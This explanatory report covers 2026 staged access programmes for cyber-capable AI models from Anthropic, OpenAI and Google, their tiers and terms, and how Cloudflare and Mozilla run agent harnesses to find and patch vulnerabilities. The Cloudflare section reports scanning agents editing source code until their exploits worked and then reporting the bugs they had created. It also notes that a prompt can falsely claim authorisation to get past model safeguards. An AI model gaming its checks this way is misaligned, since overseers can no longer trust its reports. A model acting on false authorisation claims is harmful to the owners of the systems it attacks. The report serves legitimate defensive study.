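# Staged access programmes for restricted AI cyber models: feedback, real-world testing and information sharing among participating firms

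## What are staged access programmes, and why do AI companies restrict cyber models?

In a staged access programme, an AI company gives a model first to selected organisations and then, in steps, to more users. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models), each built one around models that are unusually good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April and merged it into its Cyber Verification Program in October. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February and now runs it under the name Daybreak. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse.

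An organisation admitted to such a programme is a participant, though Anthropic calls those in Glasswing "partners". Most programmes have several access tiers, each with its own admission checks, security rules and permitted tasks.

In a public release, by contrast, anyone who opens an account can use the model. A company can release the same model both ways at once. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos model that passes cybersecurity questions to another model, Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos 5, the version with some of those blocks removed, went to trusted users, including the Glasswing partners.

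An ordinary beta test checks whether a product works and normally ends with general release. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, was in this kind of beta in August, open to every customer on the Enterprise plan. By contrast, Anthropic stated in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make the Glasswing model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, although it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better protections.

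Government evaluators, by contrast, test the model rather than use it to repair their own software. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) explained that the company had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to assess its abilities and safeguards. In June the Trump administration set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models up to 30 days before public release, according to Otto, the editor of the security news site CyberScoop.

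### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Many programs read and write video using FFmpeg, a software library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products). Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Suppose the FFmpeg flaw lets a specially prepared video file overwrite computer memory it should never touch. Most such files would only crash the player, but an attacker who works out exactly what to write, and where, may be able to make the machine run their own commands. The file that does this, or the method behind it, is called an exploit. While FFmpeg's developers don't know about the flaw, it has no fix and is called a zero-day.

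A well-meaning finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. They triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and what to fix first. Reported flaws that turn out not to be real, called false positives, still take time to check. If the flaw is real, the maintainers write a patch, a corrected piece of code. The finder publishes the details only after the fix or after a set time, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic reported the FFmpeg flaw to the maintainers, who have patched it. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing them now. Even after a flaw is patched, every product that contains a copy of FFmpeg stays vulnerable until its maker adopts the corrected version and its customers install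 it.

Defenders and attackers do much the same work until the defender reports a flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. Requests like this are called dual use. Developers train their models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and add automatic filters that watch for suspicious activity and block it. Because defenders and attackers can make the same request, these safeguards also stop honest work (also called a "false positive", in a second sense of the term). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

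The two layers can matter to very different degrees. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test made up of requests for advanced attack work, such as chains of exploits or ways around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the outer filters removed for vetted users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all the refusals came from training, so a defender who needed answers had to get a different model. Anthropic seems to rely more on the outer layer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked all fifty runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in a test of multistage cyber operations. With the safeguards loosened to the level for approved attack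 simulation, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 runs. The two tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The argument for a head start

If a request does not reveal the user's intention, a company can look at who is asking, which explains why it would vet users. Giving vetted defenders the model before everyone else needs a further argument, which starts with cost.

Many software flaws survive for years because only a few experts know how to find and exploit them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview made that expertise much easier to obtain. Within a few weeks, the company used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. It chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary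 user could take complete control of the machine.

For this premise to hold, the flaws must be real, serious and usable against systems as people actually run them. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some security experts doubted this, arguing that many of the vulnerabilities AI tools find are not necessarily new or easy to exploit. The restricted model must also be clearly better than what anyone can already use. This is hard to establish because people have been getting stronger results from existing models by giving them more computing time and a sophisticated harness, the software that gives a model tools, divides the work and collects its results. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) made this observation and concluded that safeguards could not wait for a single future threshold.

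Staged access also rests on the premise that attackers will soon have similar capabilities. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long. In February, OpenAI had likewise forecast many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. One month after Glasswing began, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent testing put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly level with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. This shows that a rival laboratory was catching up, but it does not show that attackers were.

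Staged access is most useful when attackers do not yet have an equally good model but may get one soon. Defenders gain no lead if attackers already have one. If attackers will not have one for many years, there is little hurry, and the developer might do better to search for flaws itself than to give dozens of organisations access. The lead also depends on those organisations keeping the model secure, since one stolen account could give an attacker early access.

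The last claim is that defenders who start earlier can fix the flaws first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Glasswing's purpose as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors. The model most obviously speeds up finding vulnerabilities. But the window protects people only if participants maintain the software at risk or can reach those who do, maintainers have time to triage reports and write patches, and users install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws. For FFmpeg, those users include every company whose products contain the library.

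A less obvious condition is that defenders also need to find roughly the same flaws that attackers would find later. If a large program has so many vulnerabilities that two searches rarely find the same one, attackers may still have plenty left after defenders fix a thousand.

Companies would not need to select users if safeguards could stop every attacker and let every defender through. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. This was consistent with its earlier statement only because Fable 5's safeguards gave up precision. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios' *Anthropic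 and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be turned away. OpenAI had been more confident in April. It judged its existing safeguards good enough for broad deployment of its current models and expected versions of them to suffice for stronger future models, but it kept tight restrictions on models it had deliberately trained to be more permissive.

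### What the companies want to learn

Both companies also expect something in return from participants, including feedback. OpenAI wrote in February that it would change its safeguards, and the programme itself, based on what it learned from early participants. If a filter blocks a security team's legitimate request, the team can tell the developer which request it was and why it mattered. Without such a channel, the developer has little way of knowing whether a blocked request came from a hospital's security team or an attacker.

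Staged access also allows testing in realistic settings. A benchmark gives the model a contained task with fixed scoring, whereas a bank's own systems contain old code and half-forgotten connections, and its staff must act on what the model finds. Anthropic expected its partners to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, test compiled programs from the outside ("black box testing"), secure laptops and other end devices, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in).

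Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose, and to work with security organisations on recommendations on matters such as disclosure, software updates and automating triage and patching. Its partners were to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", which let each partner decide how much to pass on and set no deadline. OpenAI also wanted participants to share what they discover, but did not specify a date or a form.

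### Two founding approaches

Anthropic first limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic chose the partners because, by its account, their systems make up a very large share of what attackers worldwide can target, so fixing them protects many people who never use the model.

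One week later, OpenAI announced that it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It wanted to admit people by clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. The company thought it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". At the end of April, it opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. In Gold's CNN report, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that cyber defence should not be a privilege of the biggest companies. Anthropic's position in the same report was that slowing the arms race with hackers requires a slower, more cautious approach.

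Some of this contrast arises because the companies were offering different kinds of model. Most of OpenAI's new users were to get versions of existing models with fewer refusals. The more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber went at first only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic was deciding who should get a model it had never released and considered too dangerous to release. The two companies' April lists also overlap, with Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks on both.

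The programmes have since grown more alike. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). In August it introduced output-only access, in which a product runs the model in the background and returns only a fixed type of result, such as a patch, so users never instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the merged programme of October, which lets security teams apply for one of three tiers, the lowest of which is open to some individual researchers. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group first. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, a level above the previous cyber model, and planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for its Daybreak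 Red tier, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

### Main steps in 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI widens its programme, adds tiers and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
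| 7 May | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure | Axios |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 additional Glasswing partners | Yeni Şafak |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 publicly with cyber tasks blocked; Glasswing partners move to Mythos 5 | Bloomberg Government, SecurityWeek |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI |
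| 21 August | Anthropic offers output-only access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Anthropic merges Glasswing into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers | CNA |

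## Which firms get access, and on what terms?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. By December 2026 a security team could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all three had published at least some of their terms. A team that only defends systems, by investigating break-ins and fixing flaws, can usually apply for the lowest tier, while one that also practises breaking in has to prove more about itself.

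### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, describes three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three offer the same models, including Mythos 5.2, the newest restricted model, but differ in how much the safeguards allow. Teams don't need the programme for everyday work, since Anthropic's public models will review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts.

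Defense Access suits people who respond to attacks. It covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, writing rules that detect intruders and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. It is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters (who look for flaws in return for rewards) and individual researchers on an ordinary paid plan. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. This tier still blocks most attack work. Help Net Security reported that 46 of 50 simulated operations in Anthropic's own test were blocked at some point.

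Red Team Access also allows authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and other attack tools, because red teams imitate attackers to find out how far a real attack would get. Only organisations may apply, and each may give access to no more than 75 people. The filters still block actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware (which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays) or testing high-risk safety systems. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but by December high demand had slowed them.

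An in-house red team must show that its organisation runs a serious security programme. A current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard is enough, and so is a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also show that its members can do the work, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted test report. An established testing firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such evidence needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and a recent redacted report or client reference.

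Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and a limit of 25 users per organisation. Anthropic intends it for teams with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. To qualify, even a power grid operator must describe what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for the review. This wording does not make clear whether the government can veto an applicant.

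Existing Glasswing partners moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used. A company that joined in April to scan its own code can therefore be in the most permissive tier, while a newcomer doing the same work would probably get Defense Access.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data or devices. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for turning an organisation away, such as that its main business is not defence or that Anthropic cannot confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether the laws where an organisation operates could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.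 A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

At OpenAI, the tier affects the choice of model as well as the safeguards. Daybreak Blue is meant for work such as incident response, malware analysis and secure code review. Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The more recent GPT-6.1 models and the flagship GPT-6 Astra keep their standard safeguards under Blue unless the organisation is also approved for Red. For GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needs Red itself.

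A Blue team gets fewer refusals on somewhat older models, while a Defense Access team at Anthropic gets the newest model with many blocks still in place. The better option for a defender probably depends on the job. One who only needs a direct answer about a piece of malware, for example, may not need the newest model.

Daybreak Red reduces refusals on all these general models and adds the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. In August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception.

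Customers with Red access need a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI first verifies the organisation's security setup, and it accepts direct API requests to the model only from an agreed list of network addresses. OpenAI planned to open the model to all Red customers within weeks of its launch, but the separate approval was still required at the end of November.

OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the work they want to do. It then weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI considerable discretion. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

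After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and users then have to turn it on for their requests. This lets the company keep its security work separate from, say, a customer chatbot that runs on the same OpenAI account. In June, OpenAI had told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work.

The table compares the two companies' terms at the end of November and the start of December.

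| Access | Who may apply | What it opens | Main limits | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Most attack work | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same models for penetration tests and exploit development | Ransomware, physical harm, tests of high-risk safety systems | Two weeks, currently longer |
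| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | The same models for testing critical systems, with the fewest blocks | Activities banned in every tier | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying individually | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | No cyber models; standard safeguards on newer general models, with some exceptions for Red organisations | None stated |
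| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on newer general models, including GPT-6.2; GPT-5.6-Cyber | No automatic access to GPT-6 Cyber | None stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest cyber model | Verified security setup | None stated |

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google began with tighter control, releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July only to governments and trusted partners, and only inside CodeMender, its software agent for finding and patching flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that limiting the model to CodeMender made it easy to permit defensive functions and disable other cyber activity.

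In September, Google put its restricted cyber models into the Fairwind Program, which already had more than 650 partners. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) wrote that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms would get priority. The first model offered to them was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, again paired with CodeMender. Other Google Cloud customers could use CodeMender with public models.

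Google then began to offer its largest models too. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon would go first to selected defenders through Fairwind, and at the end of October reported the same for Carbon in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. With Argon, Google relied much more on vetting the user and less on the limits of a tool.

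Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets conditions much like those of the other two companies. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may carry out authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis for defence or academic research. They may give the cyber model only to internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and they must track who uses it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so a firm that uses another cloud provider must first become a Google Cloud customer.

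### What participants agree to

All three companies restrict participants to authorised work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a team may test only its own systems, or someone else's with explicit permission. Authorisation distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, but a model cannot easily verify it, because a prompt can falsely claim that the owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

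None of the companies lets a participant pass on its access freely. OpenAI bars resale, sharing and use in products for customers, and directs firms with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme. Google also forbids partners to share or sell access. Anthropic allows some outside work, but it must approve each service or product separately. A security firm's staff may use Claude on a client's systems if the client receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. By December Anthropic was also accepting applications for output-only products at the Defense level, but not yet for products whose customers write their own prompts.

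Every Anthropic tier requires a second proof of identity at login besides a password. Red Team and Specialized users already need a phishing-resistant one, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake login page. From 15 December, Defense users will need one too, and they may no longer use long-lived API keys, the secret strings that let a program call the model. Until then, each key expires within seven days. The two higher tiers also require staff background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

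Data retention is harder for some organisations to accept. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse, and people may review requests that its automated systems flag. A bank or government agency might not want another company to hold a record of its unpatched flaws. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Mythos models, or for their public counterparts in the Fable line, can use the verification programme internally with zero data retention, so Anthropic stores none of their prompts or responses. For others, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's infrastructure.

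Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support human review of flagged requests, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which requires a separate arrangement. Customers with zero data retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

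In July, Anthropic described its verification programme as free to join, but participants pay for the models. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. After the launch credits, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. The equivalent prices for Mythos 5.2 are $8 and $40. Reading ten million tokens of code and writing one million would therefore cost $375 with Mythos Preview and $120 with Mythos 5.2. A real search often goes over the same code many times, which increases the saving.

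### A hospital's application

A regional hospital might have a security team of four that wants help with suspicious email attachments and a long list of possible vulnerabilities in the hospital's network. The team would also like someone to try breaking into the patient records system, and it worries about the infusion pumps that deliver drugs to patients.

The first two jobs fit Defense Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's October announcement, lists regional hospitals among the eligible operators of critical infrastructure "of any size". The hospital's Claude administrator submits one application with the registration details and a description of the work, and confirms that the login controls are in place. If the hospital is on the smaller Team plan, everyone on the plan gets access, but on an Enterprise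 plan the administrator can limit access to the four people who need it. Anthropic should answer in about two days.

Patient data could delay a hospital's use of Claude. Files from a real incident may contain medical records, and the hospital would have to decide whether to let Anthropic keep them for 30 days. A hospital without an existing exemption could remove the records before using Claude, or wait for the version that leaves data in the hospital's own infrastructure.

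The hospital would need Red Team Access for the break-in test, but its team of four is unlikely to include certified penetration testers. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. That firm then needs its own access tier, separate approval to serve customers and the hospital's permission. The hospital receives a reviewed report and does not use the model itself.

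Testing the pumps is harder still, because making a pump deliver the wrong dose could injure someone, and Red Team Access blocks work that could cause physical harm. Specialized Access has fewer blocks, but Anthropic says most critical infrastructure organisations working on defence do not need it, and the hospital would face a review with no target time. The pump's manufacturer is probably better placed to do this work, since it has the source code and can test a pump with no patient attached.

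The hospital's administrator would apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue. After approval, the administrator would enable it for the four staff, who could then use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals on attachments and vulnerability reports. For a breach test, either the hospital or the testing firm would again need Red. OpenAI allows a firm to test systems it does not own if it has explicit authorisation, but the firm cannot share its model access with the hospital.

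Both routes look manageable for planned work, but even two days is a long time in an emergency, such as when ransomware has just locked a hospital's files. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August an industry letter asked AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models for incident response during major attacks.

### The first partners

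Anthropic's eleven launch partners in April were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Nine are technology companies, one is a bank and one is a nonprofit. All have their headquarters in the United States. Many had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project.

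According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic defended its choice of these partners and the more than 40 other organisations in the first group by arguing that Glasswing helped "the most systemically important cyber defenders" gain an advantage over attackers.

Anthropic wrote that the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June brought in industries with little representation in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code many other organisations rely on. Anthropic said a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

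That figure was not a strict entry requirement, since Anthropic applied it only to "most" partners, and Anthropic did not explain how it was estimated. Still, it shows what Anthropic was looking for. A company whose records software runs in a thousand hospitals might come close to that number, but a regional hospital would not.

A fix from the software company would protect every hospital that installed it. But the company cannot find a forgotten server at one hospital, or a setting that somebody changed years ago and never changed back, because finding those requires looking at that hospital's network.

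### The fairness objection

Some of the organisations left out in April might have gained a great deal from access. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) pointed to water systems and gas suppliers, which have struggled to update old technology. The US government would normally help connect them with large technology companies, but it had spent the previous year cutting resources at its cybersecurity agency and was in a dispute with Anthropic.

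Companies that supply or run operational technology, the computers that control machinery such as pumps and valves, noticed that they had been left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout. *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes one person as saying that the people who chose the first participants "weren't thinking in those terms". The sources were anonymous, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the annoyance was, but Anthropic's own comment in June about poorly represented industries confirms the gap.

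TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program*, an Italian commentary, also objected to Google making the choice, arguing that it was distributing a public good by private criteria. Small towns, hospitals and medium-sized companies could end up with weaker tools than their better-connected neighbours, and an attacker who breaks into one of them may reach others through it. The European Union's AI Act does not settle who should have access to defensive tools, and excluded organisations had no authority to appeal to. TecnoAndroid described access as by invitation, but Google's page now explains how to apply, and Google lists healthcare among its priorities. Neither provides the independent appeal that TecnoAndroid wanted.

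Anthropic's tiers substantially answer the original complaint, at least for ordinary defensive work. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 participants in total, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. A programme of hand-picked partners could not grow to that size, but Defense Access might, because it has no default limit on users and requires little more than proof of identity, a description of the work and decent login security.

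The higher tiers still favour organisations with money and specialist staff. A bank probably already has an audited security programme, managed devices and a red team, while a municipal water company may have one person who looks after all its computers. Some of this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a poorly protected account would be valuable to an attacker if it gave access to a model with few safeguards. But it means smaller organisations will often depend on consultants for the most demanding tests.

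Access also still favours American organisations. The June group came from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by country. For Specialized Access, a European grid operator must pass a review involving a foreign government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad, which suggests that those officials have some influence over who qualifies.

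Another response is to provide money and free services. Glasswing's $100 million in credits covered heavy use of the model by its launch partners and additional participants. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to the Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. The credits can pay for scans but not for volunteer maintainers' time.

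Some newer help does not require an organisation to run a model. Anthropic (2026) introduced free regular scans for open-source projects on 8 October. Its new programme for critical infrastructure also sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power, water and transport systems. An engineer may help a utility with one overstretched technician more than access to a model would. Google's charitable arm has similarly put $36 million into 35 clinics that have given free security support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities.

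Public bodies could also do some of this work. A White House order in June asked federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global.

OpenAI's more basic reply is its argument from April that no company should decide centrally who may defend itself. Letting individuals apply for Blue fits that view. Red fits it less well now that individuals can no longer apply, and GPT-6 Cyber hardly fits it at all, because OpenAI approved the first organisations one by one.

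## How do participants test the models on real systems?

Participants in a staged access programme receive a model, but have to build or adapt most of the testing system themselves. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Two organisations have described in detail how they searched: Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of internet applications, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

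In 2025, Cloudflare began by pointing a coding agent, a model that can read files, run programs and act on the results, at a repository (the stored code of one project) and asking it to find vulnerabilities. The agent found some, but *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that in a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of one percent of what an attacker could target. By then the agent has filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software condenses the earlier text to make room, and the record of flaws already found may be lost. Cloudflare therefore built a harness that splits the search among many agents and stores their results in a database.

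### From codebase to patch

First, one agent reads the repository from the top down, assigns each subsystem to a helper and writes a document explaining how to build the program and where outside data enters it. The document also marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.

The agent uses the map to build a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can already do and what they could reach. For a public website, the attacker might be a stranger who can send requests but cannot log in. Cloudflare gives the agent about ten common kinds of attack to start from, and the agent adds others that suit the code.

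The harness then runs scanning agents, which Cloudflare calls hunters, typically about fifty at a time. Each checks one part of the code for one kind of attack. A hunter might check a single function for command injection, in which the server runs an attacker's text as a command. If it finds something interesting outside its task, it can start another agent to investigate and continue its own work. Mozilla divides the work more simply, giving each temporary virtual machine one file to search.

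Next, the hunter has to reproduce the suspected flaw. It compiles small pieces of the program, attacks them and writes a proof of concept, which is a test that triggers the flaw. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how agents would edit the source code until their exploit worked and then report the bug they had created, so the company now requires the test to work on the original code. Agents also reported truisms, such as that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it, so a hunter must now name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before filing a report.

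Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain the damage if a malicious page takes it over. Mozilla lets the model edit only the code that runs inside the sandbox, and only when the model is looking for a way out, because an attacker at that stage would already control that code.

Ordinary code then checks that the files named in each report exist. Next, a separate agent with different instructions tries to disprove the finding. This agent cannot report flaws of its own, so it has no incentive to find more. Other agents merge reports that share a cause.

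To rate a flaw, the firm needs to know whether an attacker can reach it. A flaw in a video library such as FFmpeg matters much more to a product that accepts files from strangers than to one that only plays its maker's own clips. Cloudflare therefore traces each flaw in shared code through every repository that uses that code, and considers this the most important stage. Another agent checks configuration files, internal documentation and past tickets to see whether the vulnerable code runs in the live service and whether the latest version still contains the flaw.

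Finally, an agent drafts a patch and runs the proof-of-concept test before and after applying it. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If it still fails, or other tests start failing, the harness blocks the patch. A person reviews every patch, and the agent cannot merge one into the main code. These limits make sense because a few patches released from Cloudflare's earlier experiments fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

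For a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, Cloudflare expects its agents to produce 100 initial findings, narrow them to 80 distinct bugs and propose patches for all of them in roughly 14 hours. About ten of the patches are urgent and reach production in five days. The others take 15 to 20 days because releasing 80 changes at once could break the service.

### Real code against benchmarks

Benchmarks and simulated networks let researchers compare models under the same conditions. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. It also did best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks of exploit development. But tests that reward successful attacks give little indication of how many false alarms the same model would raise in a company's code, or who would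 deal with them.

Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Reports that something was only "possibly" wrong vastly outnumbered the solid ones. False positives were more common in languages such as C and C++, which let programs manage memory directly, than in Rust, which rules out several kinds of memory error. Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged than those of earlier models and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so engineers could decide more quickly whether to fix or dismiss it.

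Review still takes many people. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits more than 100 people with contributing code, while others triaged reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla's first experiments, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false positives to be usable at scale. Agents became practical once they could run tests and discard suspected bugs they could not reproduce.

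A firm also learns whether its own procedures can keep up. Cloudflare has spoken to more than one security team that now aims to have a patch in production within two hours of a vulnerability's publication. A team whose regression tests (checks that a change has not broken anything else) take a day can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare expects faster patching alone to disappoint many teams, and recommends adding defences that stop attackers from reaching a flaw or limit the damage from one, so that a slow patch matters less.

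A count of bugs leaves out the attacks that a real system's existing defences stop. In recent years, researchers had found ways to escape the Firefox sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing prototypes by default. When Mozilla read the harness's logs, it found that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

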